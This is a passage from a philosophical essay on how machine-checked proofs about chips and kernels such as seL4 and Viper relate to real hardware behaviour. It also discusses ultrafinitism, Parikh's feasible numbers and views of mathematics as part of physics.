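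A proof that stops at a lower level also applies to fewer computers. A proof at the fifth level holds only for chips from one manufacturing process, and a proof at the fourth holds only for one chip design, which the manufacturer usually keeps secret. A proof at the third level holds for any processor with the same instruction set. Carneiro chose the third level for Metamath Zero, with Intel's x86-64 instructions, so that many people could check the proof independently and run the program. He also has to assume that the operating system stops other programs from changing the checker's memory.

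### What seL4's proofs assume

The seL4 operating system kernel controls which programs can use a computer's memory and devices. Its correctness proof reaches the C code, which is Carneiro's second level. On some processors, an automatic tool extends the result to the machine code, so users of those processors do not have to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions about everything else.

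Two of these concern code that the proof leaves out. One is that the kernel's assembly code is correct. On ARM processors this is about 340 lines, which mainly handle kernel entry and exit and direct hardware access. The other is that about 1,200 lines of boot code have loaded the kernel and put it into a consistent initial state. Engineers can test whether a particular machine starts up in such a state. More proof could also help, and the seL4 team once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against a detailed specification.

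The hardware assumption is that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. Whether this holds for a particular machine depends on whether the processor carries out each instruction as described, whether anybody has tampered with it, and whether it is running within its rated temperature and voltage.

Hardware management is a separate item because processors save time by keeping copies of data, and these copies can go out of date. A cache holds data from memory, and a translation lookaside buffer holds recent translations from the addresses that programs use to the locations of the data. The proof omits both and assumes that the assembly code manages them properly. Whether the processor ever uses an old copy after the kernel has changed the original is an empirical question.

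Virtual memory keeps programs out of each other's memory, and the proof fully covers that protection. But virtual memory also affects how the kernel reaches its own data. The team assumed that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, and justified this assumption by proving the conditions they thought were necessary. The proof assistant did not force them to find every condition, so a user has to ask whether they overlooked something about the processor.

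Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or do not misbehave, because one could overwrite the kernel. Whoever assembles the system has to find out which devices it contains and whether their drivers can send data to the wrong place.

The last assumption is that the model includes every channel through which information can flow. Only the proof that programs cannot learn each other's secrets needs it, and the seL4 team knows it is false. For instance, a program might learn something from how long an operation takes, and the model does not include timing. The theorem is still valid, but it gives no reason to expect that secrets will not leak through timing. Finding out how much leaks on a given processor requires measuring it.

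seL4 also relies on two logical assumptions, that the axioms of higher-order logic are consistent and that the proof assistant Isabelle checked this proof correctly. Its developers think that both are much less likely to cause problems than the assumptions about hardware and unverified code.

They also consider the list an advantage, since a user can examine a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. This is largely right, but some items cover far more than others. The one-line assumption "The hardware works as the model predicts" covers a processor with perhaps billions of transistors.

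### What "verified" meant for Viper

Carneiro's view depends on engineers building the device from the model that the proof is about. Engineers mostly did not build the Viper microprocessor that way.

Viper's designers described it at several levels. The top level specified its instructions. The next, a "major state" model, broke each instruction into a sequence of events. The third, a "block model", consisted of units such as the memory and the arithmetic-logic unit, which adds and compares numbers. The gate-level circuit design was lower still. Cohn's *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* describes a machine-generated proof that the top two levels agree. But both levels used the same formal expression for the arithmetic-logic unit, and the proof did not cover what that expression did, so Viper's arithmetic could have been wrong at both levels without affecting the proof.

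The block model was a more serious test because it described the arithmetic in detail. Cohn used several million inference steps to work out how the block model behaved, assuming that nobody reset the chip in the middle of an instruction and that its time-out mechanism never operated. For practical reasons, she did not finish the last step, comparing the results with the top-level specification. Nobody had formally proved anything about the gate-level design, although one of Viper's designers had checked it by an unusual method of simulation. Promotional material nevertheless claimed that the chip had been proved to conform to its specification. Another advertisement claimed that the gate-level design "has been proven to conform", which Cohn thought could be called false.

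The models also had little connection to the chip. Production had begun before Cohn's group started to verify the major state model, and the finished chips were on sale before the group started on the block model. The group found errors in the top-level specification and the major state model, but the chips did not appear to have them, probably because the manufacturers worked from different design documents. If errors in the models did not reach the chips, showing that a model had no errors was weak evidence that the chips had none.

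Cohn herself swapped the names of two lines when she translated the block diagram into logic. She deduced plausible-looking results from the faulty description, and later found the error while looking through the description unsystematically. The proof assistant could not compare the description with a diagram on paper.

Cohn guessed that proofs at such an abstract level contributed little to the reliability of real systems. She recommended that designers, verifiers and manufacturers use a common language, so that they would all work from the same models. The hardware project in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* has much of what Viper lacked, because its equivalence checkers connect the verified design files to the netlist.

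### Can the prediction be wrong?

An obvious objection to Carneiro's view is that if a proof predicts only what computers without defects will do, and any computer that departs from its model is defective, then nothing a computer does can refute the prediction. Someone could predict in the same way that sound bridges never collapse, and then call every collapsed bridge unsound.

The objection overlooks that one description can serve either as a standard for a system or as a theory of it. Turner's example is the definition of the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose a program outputs 5 for 12 and 18 instead of 6. A programmer who adopted the definition as a specification would correct the program, but someone who found the program on paper and only guessed that it computes greatest common divisors would give up the guess.

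The claim that a particular device meets a standard can be false, even though the standard itself cannot. This claim is the correspondence assumption for that device, and Turner stresses that it is empirical even if the definition serves as a specification. Suppose an engineer predicts that a chip will add two numbers correctly, and it gives the wrong sum. She calls the chip defective and replaces it, but her prediction was still wrong, and she now has less reason to trust the next chip from the same batch. If 300 chips in a batch of 1,000 fail, the standard is unaffected, but nobody should rely on a proof to predict what the other chips will do.

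Carneiro's conditional statement is different. No computer's behaviour could refute it, because if a computer satisfies its specification at every step, it follows logically that the search never prints a solution. The statement is still informative, unlike the one about sound bridges, because its condition is about individual gates and connections, while its conclusion is about a search through billions of pairs of numbers. A tester can check the gates without running the search. Similarly, an engineer who has checked the strength of a bridge's steel and the width of its beams can learn something from a theorem that bridges with those properties stand.

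Sometimes a prediction fails even though the hardware has no defect, as with the 8-bit search that printed A = 16, B = 16. Carneiro allows for such cases by making an exception for the hardware's designed limits. If every part passed its test and the wiring matched the design, but the output was still wrong, the fault would have to lie in the choice of model, the theory of how parts combine, or the proof.

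Physicists also sometimes blame the equipment instead of the theory. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported measuring neutrinos travelling faster than light. As Horsman and colleagues recount, an unexpected cable connection had produced the wrong arrival times. Blaming the cable was a legitimate way to save relativity, because people could inspect the cable without assuming that relativity was true. Similarly, an engineer who blames a chip should be able to find the fault with a test that does not assume the theorem.

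She also has to decide in advance which voltages count as 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Searle's argument that physical states have no computational meaning until an observer assigns one. If observers could assign meanings after seeing the result, no gate would be wrong. When an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 outputs 4 volts, someone could declare that 4 volts means 0 on this occasion. In practice, manufacturers publish the ranges before they sell the gates, so customers can hold them to those ranges.

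The record of seL4 is evidence that such predictions are accurate. The seL4 project reports that its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code have had no functional correctness defects since the proof was completed in 2009, despite continual testing and more than a decade of deployment. In the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the verified configurations, including code that depends on assumptions about the hardware. The project is reporting on its own product and might blame every failure on an assumption, but anyone can read the code and check whether a fault is in a verified line of C or an unverified line of assembly.

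These developers do not have quite the freedom that Carneiro describes. A company that designs a processor treats the description of its instructions as a standard, and can correct a chip that departs from it. The seL4 team did not make the processor, so for them the same description is a theory about how it behaves. If the theory is wrong, they have to change their model or their code, or claim less, as they do with timing. Their position is close to the astronomer's, except that the manufacturer was trying to make the chip behave as described.

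## Ultrafinitism and proofs that use infinite mathematics

On Carneiro's account, a theorem predicts what a chip will do because engineers built the chip to fit the model the theorem is about. But the theorem that A² = 2B² has no solution is about every positive integer, and a chip can store only finitely many of them. Most mathematicians don't worry about this, since whatever is true of all integers is true of the ones that fit in a register. Ultrafinitists can't reason that way, because they reject talk of all the integers. They hold that only numbers and proofs that somebody could actually write out or compute are meaningful, or exist at all. Chow wrote his puzzle about the two computers with them in mind.

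### Numbers that nobody can write out

Nobody has written Skewes' number, e^(e^(e^79)), in decimal form. Quanta Magazine's *What Can We Gain by Losing Infinity?* (2026) uses it to introduce the ultrafinitist's suspicion that it may not be a number.

The philosopher Michael Dummett gives the best short case for ultrafinitism, which he calls strict finitism, in *Wang's Paradox* (1975), before attacking it. People learn what mathematical expressions mean by counting, calculating and proving things. Constructivists conclude that a mathematical statement gets its meaning from constructions that people could carry out, even if only in principle. Strict finitists object that nobody learned anything from a construction too long to carry out, so they require constructions that people could carry out in practice.

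What people can do in practice depends on their notation and equipment. Dummett's example of a number that plainly can't be written out in ordinary digits is 10^(10^10), a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. A phone can now store all those digits, which take up about 4 gigabytes.

The Russian logician Alexander Yessenin-Volpin was the only person Dummett knew of who had declared himself a strict finitist and tried to rebuild mathematics accordingly. The logician Harvey Friedman once challenged him to say where the powers of 2 stop being real. Friedman asked whether 2^1 was real, and Yessenin-Volpin said yes at once. He said yes to 2^2 after a short pause, and to 2^3 after a longer one. Friedman realised that he would always get a yes, but that the yes for 2^100 would take 2^100 times as long as the yes for 2^1.

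Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, accepted addition and multiplication but doubted that exponentiation always produces a number. He thought mathematicians believe it does because they assume, on little evidence, that a numeral such as 10^100 stands for something like a row of tally marks. Daniel Mehkeri, who took part in the exchange with Chow, once asked Nelson how an ultrafinitist could believe in an eternal afterlife. Mehkeri recalls Nelson answering that there will always be a next day, but that he doubted any day would have a number that people can write only with exponentials.

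Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University goes further. He told Quanta Magazine that in mathematics "there should not be any place, neither for infinity nor God". His talk *"Real" Analysis is a Degenerate Case of Discrete Analysis* (Zeilberger, 2001) outlines a mathematics in which a finite mesh of points replaces the continuous line. The number of points is a largest prime p. Nobody can know its value, so mathematicians handle it only as a symbol.

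Even if there were a largest number, though, people could use the numbers up to it to describe bigger ones. An 8-bit processor similarly stores a 16-bit product in two registers. If N is the largest number, a pair (a, b) can stand for a·(N + 1) + b, and such pairs can represent every sum and product of the numbers up to N. Hamkins (2025) proves in *A Potentialist Conception of Ultrafinitism* that every model of arithmetic with a largest number is equivalent, in a precise sense, to a taller one that contains all the sums and products of the original model's numbers.

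### Dummett's objection

Most ultrafinitists avoid naming a last number. They say that the numbers have no last member but still don't go on for ever, and Dummett argues that this is incoherent. His argument starts from an old paradox:

The number 0 is small, and adding 1 to a small number always gives another small number. So all numbers are small.

If "small" means that somebody could write out a number's digits, both premises look true, yet the conclusion is false. Yessenin-Volpin accepted collections like that of the small numbers and compared them to the heartbeats of his childhood. Every childhood heartbeat is followed by another one in childhood, but there are fewer than, say, 2.5 billion of them.

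Dummett replies that a word which obeys such a rule is inconsistent. Suppose a row of coloured dots runs from red to blue so gradually that nobody can see a difference between neighbours. Anyone who always describes neighbouring dots alike must eventually call a blue dot red. He concludes that no collection can be both endless and bounded in this way, and that strict finitism is untenable. He accepts that the argument also makes everyday words such as "red" inconsistent, which is hard to accept. Magidor (2007), in *Strict Finitism Refuted?*, denies that the refutation works. Montesano Montessori, in *On the Coherence of Strict Finitism*, finds only some of her counterarguments successful but thinks they leave Dummett in difficulty.

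An ultrafinitist could also say that the long chain of steps from 0 to a huge number is not a proof, because nobody can follow it. Dummett has an ingenious answer. Suppose that people can follow a proof of 10,000 steps but not one of 20,000. Call n small if people can follow a proof of n + 10,000 steps. Then 0 is small, and one extra step never seems to make a difference, so a chain of 10,000 steps proves that 10,000 is small. People can follow that proof, but its conclusion, that they can follow a proof of 20,000 steps, is false.

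This answer requires two feasible numbers whose sum is infeasible, so someone who holds that the sum of two feasible numbers is always feasible can reject it. But that assumption makes other contradictions easier to derive.

### Parikh's feasible numbers

Dummett remarks that the inconsistency in a word like "red" stays hidden because nobody applies the rule enough times. The logician Rohit Parikh had already proved something very similar about arithmetic in 1971.

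Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, covering addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. As Buss explains in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, Parikh added a predicate F, where F(x) means that x is feasible, with axioms that include these:

F(0)

if F(x), then F(x + 1)

not F(θ), where θ is some particular enormous number.

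He did not allow F in the induction axioms, since induction would immediately show that every number is feasible. The theory is still inconsistent, because starting from F(0) and applying the second axiom θ times gives F(θ). The question is how long the shortest contradiction is.

The proof of a contradiction can be far shorter than θ steps. Let θ be 2^200, and call n a safe jump if adding n to a feasible number always gives a feasible number. By the second axiom, 1 is a safe jump. If n is a safe jump then so is 2n, because adding 2n is the same as adding n twice. After 200 doublings, 2^200 is therefore a safe jump. Adding it to 0 shows that 2^200 is feasible, which contradicts the third axiom. The argument takes a few hundred steps and never uses induction on F. Arteche (2021), in *Strict Finitism's Unrequited Love for Computational Complexity*, credits George Boolos with noticing that the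 proof needs only about log θ steps, and adds that other techniques shorten it even more.

Parikh's theorem limits such shortcuts if θ is large enough. If the theory with F proves a statement B that doesn't contain F, and the proof is short enough compared with θ, then ordinary arithmetic without F also proves B. So no proof that short can end in 0 = 1 unless ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent. For the theorem to apply, θ must be superexponentially larger than the length of the proof. Sazonov (1995) describes a version in which θ is a tower of 2s with 2^1000 levels, where each 2 is the exponent of the one below. In a message that Silver (1998) quotes in *unsurveyability*, Sazonov says that the shortest contradiction in such systems has a length of more than about 2^1000.

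The theorem establishes that an inconsistent theory can be completely reliable for every proof that anyone will ever write. It doesn't support the view that numbers stop around 2^200, because Parikh's θ is far larger than that. Even Skewes' number is smaller than a tower of seven 2s, so it is tiny compared with θ. Sazonov himself thought that Parikh's formalisation did not quite capture feasibility.

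### Two computers and three sizes of memory

Chow's Computer A searches for positive integers with A² = 2B², and his Computer B checks a proof that there are none. An ultrafinitist can interpret the theorem as the claim that nobody will ever see a machine like A print a solution, however large it is and however long it runs, or only as the claim that a machine like B will accept a certain text as a proof. Mathematicians think that the proof B accepts explains why A keeps failing to find a solution. But for the ultrafinitist Chow has in mind, the text B checks isn't about anything. Its symbols don't refer to integers, since there is no infinite collection of them, or to circuits or flash drives. It is therefore unclear why B's result should have anything to do with A.

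The puzzle gets worse as the number of machines grows. Chow's ultrafinitist understands the specification of a machine with a megabyte of memory and can wait for it to finish its search. She can do the same with a gigabyte and a terabyte. Chow writes that the result "is a surprise every time" to her, whereas a classical mathematician predicts all three results from one short proof.

Chow's puzzle does not depend on unusual or doubtful axioms. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky had suggested in a lecture that even a correct proof of PA's consistency gives no reason to believe that PA is consistent. Chow argues that if this is because B's behaviour is no evidence of A's, the same is true of the proof about the square root of 2.

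### From a counterexample to a contradiction

Carneiro replied within hours that if the prediction failed even though A had followed its specification, the theory used in the proof would be inconsistent. Let P(n) be a claim that a computer can check for any particular n, and suppose that B has accepted a proof, in some theory T, that P(n) holds for every n. Then T also proves P(42). Now suppose that A reports that P(42) is false. If A followed its specification, its calculation was a finite series of steps, each permitted by a rule. T can describe those steps, so somebody can copy them into a formal proof in T that P(42) is false. T would then prove both P(42) and its negation.

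For example, suppose that A outputs 17² = 2·12². If A had followed its specification, copying its multiplications into T would produce a proof of that equation, which would contradict the theorem. But the copying fails, because the rules of arithmetic give 17² = 289 and 2·12² = 288. So A did not follow its specification, and an engineer should look for a fault. The problem would lie in the theory only if every step could be copied.

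The contradiction would also be short enough for people to write out, because they would have to copy only the last check, not the whole search. Squaring a 64-bit number by the school method takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 products of binary digits, and a proof assistant can easily verify a calculation of that size. This holds however long or exotic the original proof was, provided that somebody could write it out too.

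Carneiro has therefore reduced the link between the computers to two assumptions, the correspondence assumption for A and the assumption that T is consistent, or at least that it contains no contradiction short enough to affect the prediction. Anyone who accepts both can trust the prediction.

The argument works for claims that a search will never find something, but not for claims that a search will eventually succeed. Consider PA with an extra axiom stating that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is this extended theory, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The extended theory proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed, although it never will. No run can refute the claim, because the search might always need more time. Engineers can avoid the problem by proving that a program will finish within a stated number of steps. If a theory proves that a program will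 finish within a million steps and the program doesn't, a record of those steps contradicts the theorem.

A's failure to find a counterexample also does not show that a general theorem is true. Carneiro's example is the claim that every n is less than 2^2^2^2^2^2^2^2, which is false even though it holds for every number that a computer will ever try.

### Does the ultrafinitist have to understand the proof?

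Carneiro suggested that an ultrafinitist could read "for all n" as "for all feasible n", without saying exactly which numbers are feasible. He compared this to saying that cars can cross the river as long as the bridge holds. We only need a way to tell whether the bridge is holding now, not a list of every situation in which it holds. An ultrafinitist who accepts the theorem on this reading would not be surprised when the gigabyte and terabyte machines find no solution. If a petabyte machine found one, she would suspect a bug or a hardware failure.

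Chow objected that she isn't entitled to read a whole proof this way, because a line that follows from earlier ones by the formal rules might not follow once "all" means "all feasible". For example, one version of Euclid's proof that there is always a larger prime takes a number n, forms n! + 1 and considers a prime that divides it. If n has 30 digits, n! has more than 10^30 digits, and nobody can write it out. So on the feasible reading, the second line of the proof, which forms n! + 1, is false or at least unjustified.

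This is a good objection to interpreting every line of a proof, but Carneiro's main argument doesn't require that. The ultrafinitist has to understand only the prediction, such as that A will not print a solution, and the claim that nobody will derive a contradiction in T. She can treat every line in between as a string of symbols. If the prediction fails on a machine that works correctly, she has a concrete contradiction in T, whatever the lines mean.

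### What Carneiro conceded

Chow still thought that Carneiro was assuming soundness, the property of proving only true statements, without noticing it. An ultrafinitist who has checked that X is true and that Y follows from X by the formal rules needs a reason to expect Y to be true, and a billion successful checks don't guarantee the next one. Chow argued that Carneiro's recipe for turning a counterexample into a contradiction has the same weakness, because the ultrafinitist can check that it works in each case but cannot be sure that it will work next time. The theorem about the square root of 2 would then have the same status as the claim that there are no magnetic monopoles, which physicists hold provisionally because they have never found one.

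Carneiro denied that he was assuming soundness, saying that it follows if A keeps to its specification and T is consistent. The copying argument shows that he is right about predictions that a search will never succeed. But he conceded that Chow would probably consider this "cheating", because he had assumed PA's consistency. He wrote that he had no real reason to believe that PA is consistent apart from the "obvious societal reasons". He also accepted that the assumption was open to Chow's objection about surprise, and said the puzzle could be renamed the "unreasonable consistency of PA".

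He also thought that nobody could remove the assumption entirely. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, and a stronger theory that proves it must itself be assumed consistent. Even without the assumption, a proof shows that its conclusion follows from the axioms.

Despite this concession, Carneiro has made progress. Before his reply, every theorem that predicted a computer's behaviour seemed to be a separate coincidence. His reply needs only a single assumption about strings of symbols, which covers all the theorems of a theory. Mathematicians also test this assumption whenever they use the theory's axioms, usually without meaning to. Some theories fail, as Gottlob Frege's did in 1902, when Bertrand Russell told him that its axioms led to a contradiction that took only a few lines to derive.

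Some serious mathematicians have doubted that PA is consistent. Chow recounts in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that Voevodsky, in his 2010 lecture, said he suspected somebody might find an inconsistency in PA. About a year later Nelson announced that he had found one. Other mathematicians, including Terence Tao, found an error, and the discussion *Edward Nelson claims proof of inconsistency in Peano Arithmetic* records that Nelson withdrew the claim. Nelson was a skilled mathematician who expected a contradiction and looked hard for one, so his failure is modest evidence that there isn't a short one.

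Only a short contradiction matters here. As Carneiro pointed out, if PA is inconsistent but the contradiction is too long to affect any human derivation, the predictions are unaffected. Parikh's theories show that this is possible. So instead of assuming that T is consistent, an ultrafinitist can assume only that T has no contradiction about as short as the proof and the copied calculation combined, which is weaker and suits her better.

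### How little mathematics is enough

Many predictions don't need the full strength of Peano arithmetic. Mehkeri pointed out that Robinson's Q, a theory of addition and multiplication without induction, can represent computations. If a program finds positive whole numbers that satisfy A² = 2B², Q can confirm the solution. Q is too weak to prove that no solution exists, but a slightly stronger theory can prove it.

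One version of the proof uses repeated halving. If A² = 2B², then A is even, so let A = 2C. Then 4C² = 2B², and so B² = 2C². By the same reasoning B is even, so let B = 2D, which gives C² = 2D². So C and D, which are half of A and B, are another solution. A positive 64-bit number can be halved at most 63 times before the result is a fraction, so there is no positive 64-bit solution. The length of this argument depends on the number of digits, so doubling the register to 128 bits adds only 64 halvings, but it multiplies the number of pairs the search must check by 2^128.

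Mehkeri then argued the ultrafinitist's side. He said that there are integers, and that people can add, multiply and compare them. He said that the irrationality of the square root of 2 means that A·A never equals B·B·(1 + 1), and that he could prove this. He also said that nobody had proved that exponentiation always gives a number, and he expected somebody to disprove it eventually. The proof about the square root, he argued, doesn't depend on it.

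Bounded arithmetic, a theory in Parikh's 1971 paper, suits this position well. It allows induction only for statements whose quantifiers have explicit limits, such as "for all y less than x". Buss describes Parikh's proof that this theory cannot show that exponentiation is always defined. Roughly, if the theory proves that for every x there is a y with some property of this limited kind, then there is always such a y no larger than a fixed power of x, plus a constant. The halving argument can be carried out in this theory.

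Chow granted that his puzzle doesn't directly apply to Mehkeri's kind of ultrafinitism. According to Mehkeri, the puzzle's proper target is a formalist who denies that abstract computation means anything and yet believes that nobody will find a contradiction in PA before humans go extinct. Carneiro accepted Mehkeri's correction about strength and listed Q, PA and much stronger theories of infinite sets as equally permissible, because each will either predict A correctly or yield a proof of its own inconsistency.

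Proofs that use infinite mathematics are equally permissible, but they don't deserve equal confidence. Chow mentioned statements found by Harvey Friedman that a search like A's could refute, and that follow from large cardinal axioms, which assert the existence of extraordinarily large infinite sets. Each statement implies somewhat more than the consistency of a slightly weaker axiom of the same sort. Chow expected many people to balk at predicting A's behaviour with unshakable confidence on that basis. They would be right to, because a prediction that rests on the proof alone is only as credible as the consistency of the axioms the proof uses.

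### When only a stronger logic is short enough

It would be natural to conclude that cautious people should always use the weakest theory available. But a weak theory may have no proof that anyone could write out. Boolos published an example in 1987, in a paper called "A Curious Inference". It uses an object 1, a function s (think of "the next number"), a function f and a property D:

f(n, 1) = s(1)

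f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x)))

f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x))

D(1)

if D(x), then D(s(x)).

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), where 5 abbreviates s(s(s(s(1)))). On the whole numbers, the equations make f(1, x) equal to 2x, f(2, x) equal to 2^x, and f(3, x) equal to an exponential tower of x twos. Then f(4, 3) is a tower of four twos, or 65,536, f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is larger still.

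First-order logic, the usual logic of mathematics, allows "for all" to range over objects but not over properties. The obvious first-order proof derives D(2) from D(1), then D(3), and continues until it reaches D(f(5, 5)). Techniques such as doubling shorten the proof, but Ketland reports that the number of symbols in even the shortest derivation in the system Boolos considered is at least the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 2s.

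Second-order logic also allows "for all properties", and in it the proof takes a page or two. An object counts as reachable if it has every property that 1 has and that always passes from x to s(x). D is such a property, so every reachable object has D, and it remains to show that f(5, 5) is reachable. If x is reachable, then f(1, x) is too, because each step in x applies s twice more. If f(n, x) is reachable for every reachable x, the third equation gives the same result for s(n). Applying this four times extends the result from n = 1 to n = 5. *Boolos Curious Inference*, an entry in the archive of Isabelle proofs, divides the argument into fourteen lemmas, each of which Isabelle verifies quickly.

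An ultrafinitist who accepts only first-order derivations that somebody could write out has to say that the conclusion does not follow. But the inference makes predictions about real computers. A program could go through every small collection of objects, with every possible table for s and f and every choice of which objects have D, looking for a case where the premises hold and the conclusion fails. The page-long proof predicts that it will never find one, and it would be foolish to bet against that. (For finite collections she could reach the same prediction with less than full second-order logic, by reasoning about finite sets of objects.)

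A similar example, closer to engineering, is the pigeonhole principle, which states that n pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n − 1 holes. Resolution, a simple method of reasoning that underlies many of the automatic solvers engineers use on circuits, needs proofs of this whose length grows exponentially with n. Arteche points out that the fact is ordinary and that induction proves it at once for every n. The resolution proofs are so long because resolution cannot use induction and ends up trying case after case.

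### Do physical limits support ultrafinitism?

Ultrafinitists often appeal to physics. Arteche quotes the mathematician Brian Rotman's estimate that an ideal computer could count to about 10^96 before using up all the energy in the visible universe. Rotman's main point is that there is a limit, whatever its exact value, and that classical arithmetic does not reflect it.

Many ultrafinitists have hoped that computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, would let them express such limits mathematically. Arteche argues that it cannot help them, because it classifies problems by their rate of growth and ignores fixed amounts of time and memory, however large. Chess on an ordinary board has roughly 10^120 possible games, so nobody could examine them all. But complexity theory classifies chess as easy because the board never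 grows. Arteche thinks complexity theory is really about whether a problem has structure that an algorithm can exploit, which does not depend on the energy in the universe.

He also finds the ultrafinitist's use of infinite mathematics awkward. Complexity theory assumes numbers of every size. So does one well-known way of making feasible numbers consistent, which asserts that an infeasible number exists but doesn't name one. Georg Kreisel proved that this adds no contradiction to PA, but any structure that satisfies the resulting axioms contains a copy of all the infinitely many ordinary numbers. An ultrafinitist might defend an inconsistent theory because its contradiction is too long to write out, but that means reasoning about the theory from outside, where a proof of a few lines shows that the contradiction exists.

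Arteche leaves open whether ultrafinitism is viable on other grounds. Physical limits do mean that no machine will ever carry out certain searches, but it doesn't follow that reasoning about the cases in those searches is unreliable. For example, nobody can test all 2^128 pairs of inputs to a 64-bit adder, but any one pair can be written on a page as 128 binary digits.

### What an ultrafinitist can say about a verified chip

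She can accept the proof about that adder without reservation. She can apply the induction step, which adds one cell to the row, 63 times and stop, instead of using induction to cover rows of every length. The result is a proof that somebody could print, and the largest number in it has 20 digits. She can read "every pair of inputs" as whichever pair somebody puts into the adder, without assuming a completed collection of 2^128 pairs.

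Other proofs about computers use infinite sets, or assumptions that an ultrafinitist considers meaningless. The proofs about seL4, for instance, use higher-order logic, which includes an axiom of infinity. She can still say that if the device ever breaks a rule that the proof covers, and that a finite run can break, then either the device has departed from its formal model or somebody can write out a contradiction in the logic. Both possibilities concern machines and strings of symbols, which she believes in. If she considers both unlikely, she has to consider the failure unlikely too, so the proof gives her evidence that the device will follow the rule.

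An ultrafinitist can consistently say that the proof gives her no reason to expect anything only if she also thinks that short contradictions are likely or that the device doesn't match its model. She may find it mysterious that nobody has found a contradiction, but Carneiro, who is not an ultrafinitist, has no deeper explanation. The seL4 team already lists the consistency of its logic as an assumption, and an ultrafinitist can accept that list as it stands.

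## The view that mathematics is part of physics

Chow treated theorems as physical theories when he compared the irrationality of the square root of 2 to the claim that there are no magnetic monopoles. He noted that another member of the mailing list already seemed to see theorems this way. On that view, Chow's puzzle becomes a form of the physicist Eugene Wigner's older question of why mathematics works so well in physics. It remains a separate puzzle for ultrafinitists who think that proving the theorem gives it a better standing.

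People who call mathematics a part of physics may mean that mathematicians discover and check results much as physicists do, that physical law determines what anyone can prove, or that experience could lead people to give up a theorem. These claims have different consequences for a verified chip.

### Arnold's cheap experiments

In *On Teaching Mathematics*, a 1997 address in Paris, Vladimir Arnold called mathematics "the part of physics where experiments are cheap". He said that the three altitudes of a triangle meeting at a point is an experimental fact, just like the Earth being round. He thought people could understand why 3 × 4 equals 4 × 3 only by something like counting soldiers by ranks and then by files.

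On Arnold's account, mathematicians observe special cases and then look for the point where a pattern stops. For example, they might count the ways to write an odd number as a sum of an odd number of positive whole numbers, ignoring order. There are two ways for 3, which are 3 itself and 1 + 1 + 1. The counts for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, but the count for 11 is 29. When a pattern seems reliable, mathematicians take facts that they know only approximately or with some probability, treat them as exactly true and call them axioms. Arnold calls this modelling, and he complained that mathematicians forget to compare the model with reality afterwards.

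His example is the equation dx/dt = x. Two of its solutions are x = 0 and x = e^t, and a theorem shows that different solutions never meet. But at t = −100 the gap between these two is about 4 × 10^-44, which is much smaller than an atom if x is a distance in metres. On a computer the solutions can meet, because the usual 64-bit format for fractions rounds e^-800 to 0. As in the 8-bit search, the theorem is true, but the model contains distinctions that the device cannot represent.

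Arnold's view implies that a proof about a chip is a calculation within a model, and that engineers should still test the chip. Most of Fetzer's critics would agree. Arnold also thought that a result becomes less reliable as the chain of deductions gets longer, which would count against machine-checked proofs with millions of steps. One of his reasons was that people make mistakes, so that after ten pages half the signs in the formulas are wrong. A proof checker's kernel largely removes that problem. His other reason was that axioms are never exactly true, but extra steps do not make this worse. A valid proof of any length has a true conclusion if all its premises are true, so the conclusion is at least as probable as the premises taken together. Arnold was thinking of weather forecasts, where small errors in the starting values grow. Digital circuits prevent such growth by restoring their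 signals at every gate.

Arnold did not explain what makes a theorem true. *V.I. Arnold on the teaching of mathematics*, a reply on the logicians' mailing list, observed that his text did not attempt the detailed justification philosophers would expect.

### Deutsch's physical proofs

Deutsch, Ekert and Lupacchini (1999), in *Machines, Logic and Quantum Physics*, defend a claim that sounds like Arnold's but concerns only our knowledge of mathematics. They hold that mathematical truths do not depend on any law of nature, but that our knowledge of them depends on physics because people learn about numbers only through physical objects such as fingers, brains and computers. On their account, a proof is a physical process, and its reliability depends on the physics of whatever carries it out.

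They ask why anyone trusts a computer's arithmetic. Nobody has tested every sum the machine can do, and someone able and willing to test them all would not need the machine. So part of the reason to trust it must come from physics. This is the correspondence assumption again, and it applies to the computer that checks a proof as much as to the chip the proof is about.

Their main example is a device that takes a 0 or a 1 and outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the input. A half-silvered mirror does this to a single photon. Anyone who models the device as a coin toss will expect two of them in a row to give a random output too. In experiments, an input of 0 always comes out as 1, and an input of 1 as 0. Quantum mechanics gives each route through the devices a number called an amplitude, and the probability of an outcome is the squared size of the sum of its amplitudes. There are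 two routes from 0 to 0:

0 → 0 → 0 has amplitude (i/√2)(i/√2) = −1/2

0 → 1 → 0 has amplitude (1/√2)(1/√2) = 1/2.

The sum is 0, so the output is never 0. Since two of the devices together perform NOT, physicists call each one the square root of NOT.

Deutsch and colleagues argue that the result only seems to break the rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, because the two routes are not mutually exclusive. Physicists keep the rule and change their model of the device.

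Deutsch's *Constructor Theory* (2012) goes further and calls it a misconception that logic alone settles what counts as a proof. Quantum computers might one day prove theorems by calculations whose printed steps would fill the observable universe many times over. According to *Passages of Proof*, looking inside such a machine while it worked might ruin the proof. No proof assistant could check such a result line by line, so confidence in it would have to rest on the machine's physics and on any indirect tests people could devise.

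Deutsch and colleagues also read the halting problem as a fact about physics. Turing proved that no Turing machine can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops, and they take this to mean that nobody can build certain machines. Christopher Timpson objects in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* that the theorem is mathematical and that we learn nothing directly about physical law from it. Timpson is right about the theorem taken alone. Concluding that nobody can build such machines also requires the empirical assumption that physical devices can compute only what Turing machines can. Predicting a chip's behaviour from a theorem about an adder likewise requires an empirical assumption.

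### Mill, Quine and the test of experience

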